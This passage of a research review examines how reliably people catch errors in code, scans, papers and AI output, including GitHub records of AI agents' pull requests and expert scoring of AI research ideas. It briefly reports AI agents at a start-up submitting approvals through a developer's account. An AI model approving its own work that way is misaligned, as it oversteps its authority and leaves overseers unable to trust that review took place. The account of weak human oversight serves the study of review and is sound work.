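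But 14 of the 66 reviewers found the unchecked number without being prompted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people see only familiar errors. The most common explanation was that they followed a general review practice, such as always checking what users can enter. A reviewer who asks what would happen if each number were negative can find an error they have never seen before.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about what a security prompt makes people overlook. The code in the 2022 experiment had no other planted errors. In the 2021 experiment, nobody reported the ordinary bug on the second look, but these reviewers had been told to look for a security flaw, and any who hadn't already reported the bug had missed it once. The results are also hit rates, so some of the improvement could have come from people being quicker to object to anything related to security.

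### A colleague's comment as a reminder

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) reports a direct test of whether a cue makes reviewers miss other errors. Programmers usually see their colleagues' comments while reviewing a code change. Spadini and colleagues expected a comment about one bug to make reviewers more likely to find similar bugs and less likely to find different ones, because people tend to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily.

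The 85 developers in the experiment each reviewed one of two programs containing three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Some saw a comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers then recorded who found the other two bugs.

In one program, the comment was about a "null" bug, in which code crashes if it receives an empty value. Reviewers seldom check for this kind of bug because they assume the rest of the program will not pass on empty values. In the other program, the comment was about a corner-case bug, a kind reviewers commonly look for, in which code mishandles an unusual but permitted input.

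| Subject of the comment | Bug still to be found | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null bug of a kind seldom checked | Another of the same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Null bug of a kind seldom checked | Corner-case bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner-case bug | Another corner-case bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner-case bug | Null bug of a more familiar kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

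The comment made a clear difference only when it mentioned something reviewers seldom consider. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders and do not stop people from noticing other bugs. They also checked that their participants could be influenced in this way. After seeing words containing the letter T flash on a screen, about 70% of them tended to overestimate how common the letter is.

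There is strong evidence that comments remind reviewers of the bugs they mention, but weaker evidence that they don't distract reviewers from other bugs. Reviewers who saw the comment about the null bug were 16 percentage points less likely to find the corner-case bug than those who didn't see it. With only 38 reviewers, chance could easily produce such a gap, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 points to a rise of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger experiment would at most have confirmed a trivial effect, but a real fall of 16 points would not be trivial.

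Even if the loss was real, the comment helped overall. Reviewers who saw it found 64% of the two remaining bugs, and those who didn't found 47%. But the conditions were favourable, because the programs were short and the instructions asked people to find as many bugs as possible, which discouraged them from stopping once they had found the kind the comment mentioned. On a long piece of work with little time, the loss from following up a comment might be larger.

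### When the task itself narrows the search

Radiology offers clearer evidence of narrowed attention. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

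This is a reason not to judge a review by whether the reviewer's eyes passed over the error. But a gorilla is not a medical finding, and a radiologist who misses one may be searching efficiently by ignoring irrelevant shapes. The same radiologist might still notice an unexpected disease.

*The Invisible Breast Cancer* (Williams et al., 2021) tested whether radiologists miss clinically important abnormalities that they aren't looking for. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and 66% of them missed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across in the last scan. Among 30 others asked to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. The same scan also showed swollen lymph nodes, which 30% of the first group and 10% of the second missed.

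These radiologists could obviously recognise a large breast mass, so the difference came from what they thought their job was. This probably explains the contrast with the code reviewers. A colleague's comment added one kind of bug to a search the reviewers already understood to be broad, whereas the request to find lung nodules defined the radiologists' whole search. Someone asked to check an AI-written report for invented references might likewise miss a faulty calculation.

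### Expected errors that people still miss

People also miss things they are looking for, especially when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search for tools in pictures that resembled cluttered luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

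This is the low-prevalence effect. The searchers knew what a tool looked like and kept it in mind throughout, but they had learned not to expect one. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want more evidence before they report one, which reduces both false alarms and hits. Mammogram readers also flagged fewer images when cancer was rare.

If the effect carries over to AI output, reviewers will become worse at catching errors as AI systems improve. The invented reviewer at the start of this report caught half of all errors, whether the AI was wrong 10% of the time or 1%. A real reviewer would probably catch a smaller share at 1%, so review would be worth even less than that calculation suggested. But searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading a long report or program, so the size of the effect may differ.

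An error's position can matter as much as its type. Code-review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 developers reviewed a change of five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

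One of the two bugs was a corner case, the sort developers typically look for. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found it (61%), but when it came last, only 18 of 50 did (36%). The other was a missing instruction that made the program run on into code meant for a different case. Reviewers found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

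Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said afterwards that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it. So asking reviewers why they missed an error may not reveal the reason.

Records of real projects suggest the same effect, but a much smaller one. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 changes to open-source software. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of the files in thirtieth place. More than half of all files were later part of a bug fix, so this measure must include much besides errors that reviewers overlooked. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of file in different places.

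Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need fixing later. The comments may still have helped, since reviewers may comment most on complicated files that would have needed even more fixes without them. But many comments on a file are weak evidence that it is sound.

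### Errors planted in scientific papers

Several journals have tested their peer reviewers with planted errors. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent an invented paper with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

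The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers. Over several months, it sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individuals varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so some reviewers must have found hardly any.

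In all three papers, reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments could favour one of them. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch most major errors, particularly those involving a study's context.

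This pattern partly supports the idea that reviewers find familiar errors. Medical researchers learn early to ask how a trial assigned its patients, and they can often find the answer in one passage of the methods section. Judging a study's context takes knowledge of other research, which the paper may not supply.

But reviewers can also miss familiar kinds of error. Two-thirds of them overlooked unsupported conclusions, though every reviewer knows that conclusions should follow from results. To notice when they don't, a reviewer has to remember the results while reading a different part of the paper. Something similar seems to happen with code. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which working memory was linked to finding bugs spread over several places, but only weakly to finding other bugs.

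These trials may understate how much reviewers noticed. Times Higher Education published a letter from someone who had unknowingly taken part in an earlier *BMJ* test. This reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to list more on request. The review would have scored poorly on a count of errors found, though it was arguably a good one. Reviewers who recommended publication can't be excused on these grounds.

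Training did little to improve reviewing. In the *BMJ* trial, two groups received short courses and found about 3.1 and 3.0 major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.1 in an untrained group. The advantage was gone six months later. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, compared with 76%), but because every paper in the trial was badly flawed, this could mean that training made them more discerning or merely harsher. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four trials with 616 reviewers, found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although results differed considerably between trials.

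None of these trials varied what reviewers expected to find. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues that came closer. They sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a report on a medical trial. The versions differed only in the main result, which was positive in one and showed no difference between the treatments in the other.

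Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They also rated the positive version's methods more highly, although the methods were identical, and were more likely to recommend that version for publication. They evidently checked the positive version less closely, perhaps because they welcomed its finding or felt less need to explain it by looking for faults. Reviewers could be similarly lenient with an AI system that produces answers people want to hear.

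Low detection rates also limit what a reviewer can conclude from finding nothing wrong. Suppose a paper contains three major errors and a reviewer has an independent one-in-three chance of noticing each. The reviewer will find none of them about 30% of the time.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of AI agents produce research notes, draft papers and proofs in several scientific fields, faster than the two of them could review the output. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. How encouraging this is depends on how many errors their checks would have caught. They had a proof assistant verify some results step by step, and those results don't depend on a reader's attention in the same way.

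### How much of the claim holds

The best-supported part of the claim is that reviewers overlook errors they are not thinking about, including many they could recognise. Two randomised comparisons in code review, one testing security instructions and the other a colleague's comment, found large effects of this kind. Specialists also missed the breast mass in the lung scans, though it was far more conspicuous than the coding errors.

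Reviewers sometimes find errors they don't suspect. Some people found the unchecked number and the seldom-checked null bug without any prompt. Reviewers also don't reliably find the errors they do suspect. Those who knew they were looking for security problems still missed roughly half of them, and people missed targets they knew how to recognise simply because the targets were rare or came last.

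A cue seems to widen or narrow reviewers' search depending on how they understand it. A reminder about a neglected kind of error can prompt them to look for that error too, while an instruction that defines the whole task can lead them to ignore nearly everything else. This distinction comes from comparing radiologists with programmers, since none of these experiments gave the same reviewers both kinds of cue. It also remains uncertain how many other errors a reminder causes reviewers to miss.

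It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI output, because the reviewers in these experiments were checking medical images, or code and papers that people had written. They had learned which errors are likely by seeing human mistakes for years. A programmer who sees clumsy code may expect other faults nearby, but a language model can write a tidy, well-explained program with a serious error in it. If AI systems make different mistakes from people, reviewers may look in the wrong places. Reminders could then be especially useful, provided that someone already knows which errors a system tends to make.

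The experiments also leave out the most valuable AI outputs, those that are both surprising and correct. Researchers planted errors and counted how many people found. A warning that helps reviewers find more mistakes might also make them reject more good ideas that they had not thought of themselves. To find out, researchers would have to give people both errors and surprising correct outputs, vary the warning, and count the wrong rejections as carefully as the errors caught.

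## Records of how people review code written by AI

In those experiments, researchers chose the errors and knew where they were. Public software projects instead provide records of how thousands of programmers have treated AI-written code in their ordinary work.

Many projects store their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. To propose a change, a programmer opens a pull request, a page that shows the change line by line. Other people can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve the request. Someone with permission then merges the request, which makes the change part of the project, or closes it without merging it. AI coding agents are programs that carry out a whole programming task and submit the result themselves. In 2025, they began to open pull requests in large numbers.

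AIDev, the dataset behind most of the research, contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers mostly use the subset covering popular projects from December 2024 to July 2025. The agents of that period were much weaker than those of late 2026, so their mistakes were probably easier to spot.

GitHub records what each account did, but not how carefully anyone read the code. A programmer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who approves it unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review, by a person or an AI tool, for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. The paper notes that people may have inspected some of these without leaving a record.

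The share of requests without a recorded review also depends on which projects are counted. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, only 28.9% of the agents' requests had no recorded review. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Even a recorded approval may not be a person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a start-up where AI agents submitted approvals through a developer's account.

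### Approval rises with experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked in *Habituation at the Gate* whether people review agents' code less strictly as they get used to it. For each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, they compared the earliest reviews with the latest. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
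|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. The rise in approval was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

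Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, meaning that people inspect less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that people whose approval rates rose by more than 10 points also left about half a comment fewer per review, while people whose rates stayed level commented as much as before. But most comments point out something to fix, so someone who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read.

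The way GitHub counts reviews could also produce part of the rise. One pull request can receive several reviews, and about half of all reviews were only comments, with no approval or request for changes. If a reviewer comments twice before approving one change and only once before approving the next, the share of reviews that are approvals rises from one in three to one in two, although the reviewer's standards are the same.

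The benign explanation is that the code got better. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and developers may have learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they ran three checks that bear on whether it improved.

In a first analysis of each reviewer's approvals, the number of reviews the person had already done predicted approval, and the date hardly did. If better agents explained the change in approval, one would expect the date to matter more. But the date and the number of past reviews rise together for any one person, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers also get better with experience at asking for the code they review, and this analysis can't rule that out as the cause.

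The median agent pull request did not get shorter, so having less to read doesn't explain why reviewers approved more. Better code could still explain it, since code can improve without getting shorter.

Between January and July 2025, the approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7% to 41.7%, while the rate for human changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient in general. Growing trust in agents could explain this pattern, but so could agents improving while people did not.

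*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviewers, somewhat weakens the case for habituation. It tested whether their comments became emptier with experience and found no clear decline, across 10,104 comments, in the variety of words, references to specific code or requests for action. The average comment was about 17.5 words long in both the first and the last tenth. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so a manager who watched the language for early signs of careless review would probably notice too late.

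Reviewers left fewer comments, but their comments were as specific as before. Finding fewer faults would explain this at least as well as having stopped reading. But this test leaves out anyone who approved code without commenting, and careless approvals are likely to come without comments.

### More changes reviewed, but often by the person who asked for them

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found the opposite trend in the pull requests of 2,860 projects up to February 2026 (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026). In mid-2025, the projects merged more than half of agents' changes with no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for changes written by people. The median time before a project merged an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

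Both findings can be true, because Yu and colleagues measured what people decided when they reviewed a change, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed it. If a project starts reviewing routine changes that it used to merge unread, its reviewers will have easier work and may approve more and comment less. The periods the two studies cover also overlap by only a few months.

The Carnegie Mellon data also record who took part in discussing each merged change.

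| People in the discussion | Changes by agents | Changes by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who opened the request or invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures average over the whole period and weight every project equally, which is why the share with no human review is much higher than the 12% at the end of the period. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who invoked the agent, someone else looked at 25.4% of agents' changes and 48.0% of human ones. If the author is the agent, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agents' changes rises to 65.5%.

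Agarwal and colleagues regard both choices as defensible, and they show that the method of averaging matters too. Only about a quarter of agents' changes involved someone besides the developer who invoked the agent. But when the researchers left out unreviewed changes and looked at each project month by month, every reviewed agent change had involved a second person in about half of the project-months.

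Whether a reviewer catches an error depends less on who counts as the author than on which mistakes the reviewer is likely to share. The developer who invoked the agent knows what they wanted, so they are well placed to notice if the code does something else. But if their request rested on a misunderstanding, they will probably approve code that repeats it. A colleague who had no part in the request is less likely to share the misunderstanding, but colleagues took part in far fewer of the agents' changes.

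Agents' changes were also more likely to receive no review comments (50.2%, compared with 37.9% of human changes). In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

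Comment counts can also overstate how closely people review AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more exchanges when people review AI-written code than human code, but agents prolong these conversations by replying. The counts also include instructions to AI tools, such as to fix a failed check. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' changes with human ones, such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on the agents' changes and 2% of their comments on the human changes.

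Programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly than the public records suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The public records, however, show quick merges and little discussion. The survey covered different people, though, and they may have been thinking of the changes they read closely rather than the ones they let through.

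### What reviewers examine and why they reject changes

In projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' changes that no person had reviewed varied widely by type. It was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type.

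The researchers suggest that projects save their attention for the changes they consider risky. A wrong test doesn't break the program directly, but it can hide a fault elsewhere for a long time, so giving tests less attention may still be risky. The review rates also don't include how often agents get each type of change wrong, which we would need to know to judge whether projects skip the right ones.

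Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 review comments on AI agents' code changes by subject. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned whether the code worked correctly or how it implemented a feature. Refactoring accounted for 14%, documentation for 11%, style for 10% and security for 3%. The model's labels matched a human's about 79% of the time.

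Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) labelled 340 comments by hand in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* and found a different balance. Between 53% and 59% concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, and 18% to 25% concerned functional defects. The two studies define their categories differently, so a suggestion to build a feature another way could count as implementation in the first and as ease of change in the second.

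Reviewers notice more than surface faults such as bad names and untidy layout. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, 18% of the comments by a project's main contributors proposed a different solution, which requires an idea of what the code is for. Earlier researchers found the same emphasis on ease of change in reviews of human-written code.

Some review comments draw on knowledge that the change doesn't contain. In one case, an agent wrote documentation recommending a function for evaluating data, and the reviewer replied that people more commonly used another function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, searched 92,042 comments on agents' changes for references of this kind and found them in 6.5%. The search was automatic and missed many references, so the true share is probably higher. Farrag found no robust difference between agents'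 changes and human ones.

All these comments are about faults that a reviewer noticed. If an agent solved the wrong problem and nobody realised, nobody commented on it. The records can therefore show that reviewers sometimes catch failures of design and intent, but not how many they miss.

Reasons for rejection are harder to find. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests in full for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*

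| Reason for rejection | Share | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's work failed | 35.7% | Failed tests, or a reviewer reporting that the change did not work |
| Circumstances of the project | 31.2% | Duplicate work, a newer change, inactivity |
| No visible reason | 33.1% | Closed without explanation |

Rejection is thus a poor sign that the agent made a mistake, since a project can also reject working code that it doesn't want. Even the first group contains mostly visible failures, because the researchers needed a failed check or an explicit complaint to put a case there. *VeeReview* (2026) describes another study, in which projects rejected 46% of the fixes that agents proposed, for reasons that included relevance as well as technical problems. In a study of Claude Code that Farrag summarises, most rejections with a stated reason concerned the project's context.

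Wrong rejections would be hardest to find in the unexplained third of closed requests, because the record may look the same whether the maintainer rejected a bad change or a good one they didn't understand.

Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged requests. In 79.1% they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or corrected the code. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers accepted about three-quarters of agents' changes without editing them. Both results could reflect good code or inattentive review. When developers merged changes they had requested themselves, occasional contributors to a project ran no automated checks on 19% of those changes, compared with 11% for main contributors.

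### Fixes after merging

To tell whether reviewers approved code because it was good or because they were inattentive, researchers need to know what happened to the code later. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closest to showing this in *Who Finishes the Job?*. They followed merged changes for 30 days and looked for later repairs. A fix to the same file followed 22.9% of agents' changes, but the figure fell to 4.5% after human annotators and a language model checked whether each fix really corrected the earlier change.

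Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of human ones needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents may have made more mistakes, or reviewers may have missed more of them. Some of the gap could also arise because a developer with an agent can fix a small fault the same day instead of leaving it for months. Of the fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the agent that had made the change.

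Within a single project, agents' changes that received more review were more likely to need a fix later. A change with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing one. Across all projects together, the changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. The within-project result is the opposite of what we would expect if review caught most errors, but the likely reason is that reviewers comment most on troublesome changes, as in the open-source records that Rahman, Codabux and Roy examined. The number of separate revisions an agent had made was a stronger warning sign, since a change with ten times as many revisions had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

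Counting follow-up fixes underestimates errors, because a fault is counted only if someone notices and repairs it within 30 days. Code with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success, and so does a clumsy design that will slow the project down for years. Other measures of quality after merging are also inconclusive. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that being merged was a poor guide to the quality of the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study, in which people changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it.

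Researchers also can't use fixes alone to calculate what share of faulty changes a reviewer catches. They would need to know how many faulty changes reviewers stopped, and they can't find that by counting rejections, because rejected changes include duplicates, abandoned experiments and perhaps good work.

### Novelty and usefulness are missing from the records

None of these datasets measures novelty, because GitHub doesn't record what reviewers expected before opening the page. A comment that proposes another solution shows that the reviewer expected something different, but a reviewer who is surprised and approves anyway leaves no record of that surprise. The type of change doesn't measure novelty either, since a bug fix can be obvious or ingenious.

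The datasets don't measure usefulness either. A merge shows that someone accepted a change, and a follow-up fix shows that it had a fault. A change that saves a project months of work counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. *AIDev* (2026), which presents a dataset of agents' changes, lists as an open question which of those changes even remain in use without being reversed or urgently repaired.

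The records therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that review works least well where AI output is most valuable. They do show that in mid-2025 people often didn't review AI-written code at all, so what a reviewer would have known made no difference in those cases. AI companies may have moved further toward skipping review than public projects have. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code anymore.

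An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise in their survey, bears more directly on the claim. Labelling a revision as human or AI made no detectable difference among the 385 developers, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Complex code is harder to check, but it isn't necessarily novel or valuable.

Researchers could still look for wrong rejections in the public records, because GitHub usually keeps the code of rejected pull requests. If a project closed an agent's bug fix without explanation and months later merged a person's fix that did the same thing, the first decision was probably a mistake.

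## Research ideas, scientific claims and proofs judged by experts

In research, AI output can be new to every expert in the field. When reviewers first read a proposed experiment, a claim about a gene or a proof of an open conjecture, they have no known answer to compare it with, whereas radiologists looking for cancer and programmers looking for bugs know roughly what a correct answer looks like. Sometimes someone later runs the experiment or checks every step of the proof, which shows how good the reviewers' first judgement was.

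### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts judge ideas for new ways to prompt language models. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers had scored proposals written by human researchers and by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 other researchers and gave each one an idea to carry out, chosen at random within the topics that person preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea.

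The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 experts then scored the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with each idea.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
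| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score measures how well reviewers expected a method to work before the experiments, and how well they judged it had worked afterwards. AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead of human ideas to 0.66 behind. That deficit is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but each paper received four or five reviews, so they aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. If each idea counts once, the deficit could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that AI ideas fell further than human ideas. They lost 1.88 points while human ideas lost 0.05, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

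An idea's early score was also a poor guide to its later one. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54 for AI ideas and −0.44 to 0.47 for human ones. So the reviewers may have been moderately good at predicting the later scores, especially since differences in how well people carried out the projects would have weakened the correlation.

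Experts did not even agree on which ideas were new. The early and late novelty scores were essentially uncorrelated for both AI ideas (−0.02) and human ideas (−0.08), although whether an idea is new shouldn't depend on whether it works.

The reviewers' comments help explain why they overrated the AI ideas. Before there were any results, they often judged an idea as if it would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might be useless. Reviewers who saw the results also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs, which hardly anyone had raised earlier.

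Some AI ideas also included ambitious studies with human judges, such as native speakers of several languages. In six projects, the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the scores of AI ideas still fell much further than those of human ideas.

These reviewers overrated ideas they found novel, whereas the mammogram readers dismissed findings they couldn't see. But the experiment doesn't show that novelty caused the overrating, because the AI ideas differed in other ways, such as having less practical experiments. Reviewers were also no better at predicting which human ideas would succeed, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in judging any idea before someone tries it.

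### How often experts agree about proposals

If experts can recognise a good proposal, they should at least tend to prefer the same ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with ten AI safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. They scored 135 project proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with about six minutes for each, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

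Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion preferred the same proposal in each pair. People choosing at random would agree half of the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set: strong confidence after discussion and a clear gap in scores | 77% |

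Discussion improved agreement only among researchers who were strongly confident afterward. The 77% agreement rate applies to 92 pairs selected because one researcher had a clear and confident preference, so agreement on a typical pair is much lower.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. More time would prevent some misreadings, and an experiment could show whether a technique works, but not how much weight researchers should give importance relative to feasibility.

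A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that six minutes was enough time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show which researchers were right, and those who agreed may have shared a mistake.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round without telling the judges. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

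### Do experts reject unusual ideas?

The researchers in the TASTE experiment did not seem to dislike novelty. Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare the proposals, and the researchers tended to prefer those the models rated as newer and less practical. However, this measure of novelty depends on the models' judgment, and a proposal that is new to the field may not surprise a particular reviewer.

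Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, deliberately looked for ideas that existing researchers would be unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks, such as training techniques and ways of measuring performance. One model estimated how well a combination of blocks fits together (its coherence), and another estimated how far it lies from the past work of any group of authors (its unavailability). With both measures on a common scale, they ranked combinations by

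score = 0.3 × coherence + 0.7 × unavailability.

A language model then turned each of the best combinations into a short research idea. On average, experts rated these ideas about as highly as those from the strongest comparison method, in which a language model chose the combinations itself, so unusual combinations did not lower the ratings. But Si and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such ratings predict which ideas will work.

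To find out whether reviewers reject good ideas, researchers have to try the rejected ones as well. Kanke (2026) did this in *RTASTE*, with AI systems in every role. Six models proposed 415 small experiments inspired by recent papers and ranked them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415, and AI judges assessed the results.

The judges considered 126 of the experiments non-obvious steps beyond the original paper. Of these, 73 (58%) proved sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 of the other 289 (42%). Part of the gap may be due to which models proposed the experiments. The non-obvious experiments also met their targets less often, perhaps because the two models that proposed most of them set stricter targets. A reviewer who approved only experiments with predictable results would have rejected many of the worthwhile ones. Kanke's experiment can't show how human reviewers would have chosen,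 but the same design would work with people.

### Which scientific claims hold up

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on what it has found. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists did their own analysis or searched the literature, without seeing the code or papers behind each statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

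| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Report of what the literature says | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Interpretations were the least accurate statements, but Mitchener and colleagues did not compare accuracy between more and less novel statements. Although interpretations are a natural place to look for original ideas, some may repeat what textbooks say, and a data analysis may also reveal something new. There were also only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

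Mitchener and colleagues blame the low figure on Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. The figure is also harder to trust than the other two, because the scientists could rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but had to rely more on their own judgement to assess an interpretation. Reviewers therefore have the least evidence for checking the statements that most need review.

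The amount of checking is a problem too. A typical Kosmos report describes three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of the 25 claims behind each discovery would be wrong.

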